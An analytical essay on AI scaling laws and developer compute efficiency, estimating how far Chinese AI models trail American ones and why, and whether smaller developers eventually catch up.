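Plotted against compute C on logarithmic axes, a developer's reducible loss, K/C^a, is a straight line. K sets the line's height and a sets its slope. If two developers' lines have the same slope but different heights, the weaker developer needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute to reach the same loss, as with the old and new methods compared earlier.

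Suppose that multiple is 3. At equal compute, the weaker developer's reducible loss is 22% higher than its rival's. Ten times the compute still cuts that loss by 34%, the same percentage as for the rival, so the rival's returns carry over in full.

A difference in slope matters more the further the developer scales up. The table compares the usual exponent with one of 0.160. The last column gives the extra factor of compute that the developer with the lower exponent needs to match its rival's percentage cut.

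| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible loss at 0.178 | Cut at 0.160 | Further compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 34% | 31% | 1.3 times |
| 100 times | 56% | 52% | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 67% | 2.2 times |

The difference is small enough to miss over a single tenfold step. It matters most to a developer that wants to follow a rival through several generations of models.

Developers can differ greatly in the performance they get from the same training compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted each model's MMLU-Pro score to its training compute, release period and developer, then converted the developer's contribution into a multiplier on compute. They estimated that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers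 and that Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient.

Their formula uses the same slope for every developer, so it can't show whether slopes differ. It also shows that a developer's average is an unreliable guide to its next model. After allowing for size, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

### Conditions for the returns to persist

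A rival's returns should carry over if six conditions hold, and a developer can check each one before committing to the full run.

| Condition | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The same recipe | The method helps only in large runs, or the rival has published only part of it | Train the old and new recipes at three or more budgets and see whether the saving in compute holds |
| Comparable data | Different text changes the level, and perhaps the slope | Repeat two pilots on a public text collection and score every model on the same held-out text |
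| Hardware that supports the recipe | Slow links or a missing number format force changes to the model | Repeat a pilot on the planned chips and measure speed on the largest cluster available |
| Enough compute for RL | Part of the rival's gain came after pretraining | Run RL on pilots of two sizes and compare the gains |
| Outside help that continues | The developer loses a teacher model, rented chips or a supplier of training tasks | Fit a second curve without that help |
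| A target within the tested range | The curve bends beyond the largest pilot | Hold out the largest pilots and see how far the forecast stays accurate |

The hardware condition is hardest to meet for recipes that move a lot of data between chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia's NVLink connections are over ten times as fast as the standard ones used with Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei's own network, built for its CloudMatrix 384 system, has less than half the bandwidth of NVLink, and common AI software supports it less well.

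Alibaba's Qwen3-235B shows why RL needs a separate check. Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) gives the April 2025 version a score of 139.4 and the July reasoning version 145.3, though their estimated training compute is the same. At the earlier illustrative rate of 10 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain of about six points would look like the result of a pretraining run about four times as large. A competitor that paid for such a run without Alibaba's later training could gain much less than it expected.

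In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that are homegrown and those derived from the United States. They trace the American contribution to smuggled chips, distillation, purchased RL environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. Only the homegrown part can safely be extrapolated to a future with stricter controls.

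### Rerunning the pilots

The most informative test is to train the rival's recipe, or the nearest public version, at several budgets on the developer's own chips and data. Comparing the level and slope of the resulting curve with the rival's then checks several of the conditions at once.

Pilot runs at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP together use about a thousandth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run. Suppose both developers' curves share a known floor. If random error moves each pilot's reducible loss by about 1%, the difference between their slopes has an uncertainty of about 0.003, so a gap of 0.018 would be unmistakable. With errors of 5%, the uncertainty rises to 0.014, and the same gap could easily be chance.

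The developer should compare levels at a compute budget near the middle of the pilots' range. K is the reducible loss at a single operation of compute, so a small error in the slope changes it a lot. In the middle of the range, if each pilot has an error of 1%, the developer can estimate the difference in level to within about 4% of compute.

If the developer's slope is lower than the rival's, it can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. It repeats the pilot runs with public text on its own chips, then with its own text on rented Nvidia chips. If only the switch to public text raises the slope to the rival's level, the developer's own text is the cause.

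Most leading developers don't publish their pilot runs. A developer can sometimes use a rival's open-weight base models instead, if they come in several sizes and it measures their losses on the same text. But the smaller models may have been distilled from the largest, which would make the family's slope look too shallow. When only benchmark scores are available, the developer can estimate the rival's level but should treat its slope as unknown.

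### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The usual comparison between Chinese and American models measures the lag in months. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese ECI score so far and finds how long ago the best American score was last at or below that score, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. In December 2025 it was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3 from April.

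A more recent comparison by Epoch AI covers open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier as a whole gains 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The two estimates of the lag differ because the best American score rises in jumps, so a model can be many points behind a leader that is only a few months old.

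The gap seems to have widened since then. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), American models took the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index on December 8. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap was 4 points in January, but the index has changed and now gives 60% of its weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex agent tasks. A better comparison uses only the new version, on which the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month.

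Score trends by date reveal little about how much scores improve with compute, which is the slope in a scaling law. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, personal notes by tomwong001 from May 2026, describes the two countries' best scores as having "similar slopes, staggered starts", six to nine months apart. If American compute grew faster over that period, similar slopes would mean that Chinese developers gained more from each increase in compute or had more help from elsewhere.

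Epoch AI's data can't settle which, because the Chinese models in it used such similar amounts of compute. From DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K2 Thinking that November, nearly all those with a compute estimate used between 3.0 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Their scores ranged from 136.5 to 145.3, so other factors produced almost all the variation. The main exception, Qwen3-Max, used an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 145.3, no better than a sibling model with a third of the compute. That comparison is weak, since the compute estimate is speculative and only the sibling was a dedicated reasoning model. The Chinese record up to 2025 therefore gives some evidence about level but almost none about slope.

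### How much of the lag compute explains

Estimates of China's compute deficit vary widely. *US vs China*, an online compilation, cites Epoch AI's March 2025 count of large clusters, which found the equivalent of 850,000 H100s in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of about eight. The count covered only 10–20% of the world's clusters. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put American laboratories' compute advantage at 10 to 100 times. The Huxiu article includes an estimate that one leading American laboratory has over 36 times DeepSeek's compute.

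If both countries have equally good methods, the expected lag in years is

ln(deficit)/ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth in the effective compute of the developer that is behind. With an eightfold deficit and methods that improve sixfold a year, this gives 14 months. The actual lag of seven months accounts for a factor of only 6^(7/12), or 2.8, out of the eight. Another factor of 2.8 is left to explain.

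That calculation holds the Chinese developer's compute fixed while it catches up. China's total computing power has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if training runs have grown as fast, much less is left over. The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions.

| Yearly growth assumed | Expected lag, eightfold deficit | Factor left to explain | Expected lag, 36-fold deficit | Factor left to explain |
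|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods 6 times, compute fixed | 14 months | 2.8 | 24 months | 13 |
| Methods 6 times, compute 2.5 times | 9 months | 1.6 | 16 months | 7.4 |
| Methods 3 times, compute fixed | 23 months | 4.2 | 39 months | 19 |
| Methods 3 times, compute 2.5 times | 12 months | 2.5 | 21 months | 11 |

In the newsletter Exponential View (2026), Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic argue that Chinese laboratories developed a large "efficiency moat" under export controls. According to AgentWiki's account of the claim, Chinese models trail by six to eight months, while compute alone would predict two to three years. If progress is sixfold per year, a lag of two to three years corresponds to a compute deficit of 36 to 216 times, and shortening it to six to eight months requires an efficiency advantage of 11 to 88 times. If progress is threefold per year, the deficit is 9 to 27 times and the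 required advantage is 4 to 16 times. The claim is therefore hard to use in a forecast unless it comes with a rate of progress.

Comparing individual training runs avoids having to guess how each company divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times as much as the Qwen3 reasoning model released two weeks earlier, and GPT-5 scored 4.7 ECI points more. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, Qwen3 used compute 4.6 times as efficiently as GPT-5. The factor is 3.5 if it adds 8 points and 5.9 if it adds 13.

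But the result depends on which American model one picks. By the same method, GPT-5 was about 14 times as efficient as xAI's Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 2.6 points lower. Epoch AI labels both American compute figures speculative. Even so, efficiency appears to vary at least as much among American developers as between Alibaba and OpenAI, so it looks more like a property of particular models than of a country.

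### What could make up the difference

Efficiency gains multiply, so three advantages worth 1.4 times each would account for a factor of 2.8. No single explanation has to be large.

Better engineering is the most flattering explanation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) accepts that scarcity pushes developers to save compute and try risky ideas that a richer laboratory might avoid, and it credits DeepSeek with notable inventions. It still doubts that poorer laboratories innovate faster overall, because richer ones can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts more weight on talent, noting that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated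 there. Those figures make strong engineering plausible, but they don't show how much compute it saves.

Published methods help too. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that China's open ecosystem lets its laboratories work close to the frontier despite limited compute. Such sharing can explain why a Chinese laboratory keeps up with other Chinese laboratories, but it explains less well an advantage over American laboratories, which can read the same papers. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI notes that a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) also continue to use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research.

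Distillation is the best candidate because it mainly helps the developer that is behind. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that it can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which could account for the whole factor of 2.8. It also needs little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

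Smaller student models benefit less from distillation. On the science test GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation also can't replace large-scale RL.

If distillation currently doubles a Chinese developer's effective compute, ending it would lengthen the developer's lag by three to five months under the sixfold assumptions in the table. A seven-month lag would become 10 to 12 months.

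Undeclared compute could explain a gap between chip counts and results. SemiAnalysis estimates that there are 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, which would be about 1.3 million H100s at the ratio Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's data centres. That is twelve times the Chinese total in the March 2025 count, although the count was partial and the estimate is more recent. If the true deficit were fourfold instead of eightfold, the leftover factor in the first row of the table would fall from 2.8 to 1.4.

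But hidden chips can't explain the comparison between Qwen3 and GPT-5, because outsiders can estimate the compute of an open model's final run from its parameters and training tokens, whoever owned the chips. Extra chips would help mainly by allowing more experiments, which improve the training recipe but aren't counted in that estimate.

The choice of benchmark affects the apparent AI gap between the US and China more than anything else. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis for June that cited LiveBench rankings. By October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. Two months later, the Artificial Analysis index showed an 18-point gap.

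The same difference in compute produces a smaller gap in percentage scores when a test is easier for all models. In Mertens and colleagues' fit, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. This raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95% and a score of 97% only to 98.6%.

Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected for its Kimi K3 model in July, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, so selection alone doesn't explain its strong results. But if training aimed at popular tests raises Chinese models' scores by even 2 ECI points, the true lag is nearly two months longer, and the leftover factor falls from 2.8 to 2.2.

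Distillation and uncounted chips could together explain the leftover factor without any Chinese advantage in engineering if the compute deficit is eightfold, but probably not if it is 36-fold. Epoch AI concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute can narrow the gap several-fold but probably can't close it.

### Whether smaller developers catch up anyway

A smaller developer may not need its rival's returns if those returns are about to flatten. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every training run with one that starts at the same budget and spends 3.57 times more each year. Both benefit from hardware that gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and from methods that improve 2.8-fold. With the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, the difference in their losses after t years is

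ΔL = A[(g_m g_h)^t C₀]^(−0.155) − A[(g_m g_h g_i)^t C₀]^(−0.155)

Here g_m, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors for methods, hardware and spending, C₀ is the starting compute of 10^20 FLOP, and A is 1,070. The difference peaks at 0.20 nats after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten, although the larger developer by then spends over 300,000 times as much. The difference shrinks because both losses are approaching the same floor.

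The same assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion if one measures the gap in years. After ten years, the small developer has the effective compute that the large one had 4.8 years earlier, and it falls almost half a year further behind each year.

Gundlach and colleagues call the evidence from benchmark scores inconclusive. Models in a fixed price range had nearly caught up with the best models, but the gap for models of a fixed size was steady or growing. The researchers are also unsure whether the argument holds for RL and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text does not contain, or for contests in which a small advantage decides the winner.

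Their group's paper a year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that two developers' results must eventually converge on any measure that rises smoothly with compute and has an upper limit. On measures without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is an extremely slow rate.

Closely related measures can fall on opposite sides of that line. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point, but the first has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has the same chance of finishing one of about 690. A customer who checks the work after every step will hardly notice the difference, while one who wants to hand over a month's work will pay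 for the better model.

The proof doesn't establish how soon the gap closes, which a planner needs to know. It also assumes that better methods reach everyone. If only half of each year's progress spread, the small developer's methods would improve 1.67-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, and the loss gap after ten years would be 0.21 nats instead of 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues reply that some shared progress is enough for convergence in the long run. Frontier developers could still widen their lead first, particularly if their best models speed up their own research.

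If the argument holds, export controls on chips would delay a rival on abilities with a ceiling but could hold it back indefinitely on abilities without one. Mertens and colleagues, who share an author with both papers, conclude from past scores that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, so developers without enough of it are likely to fall behind. They also find that the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. These results are compatible, because a smaller developer can keep reaching old targets with less compute while the frontier advances.

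Chinese developers are in a better position than the developer with the fixed $1,000 budget, because their compute is growing too. If they continued to have an eighth of their American rivals' compute and everything else were equal, their reducible loss would remain about 45% higher and they would stay the same number of months behind, even as the gap in total loss shrank. If compute kept growing fourfold a year at the leading American laboratories and 2.5-fold in China, and methods improved sixfold a year for both, the lag would grow by about two months every year.
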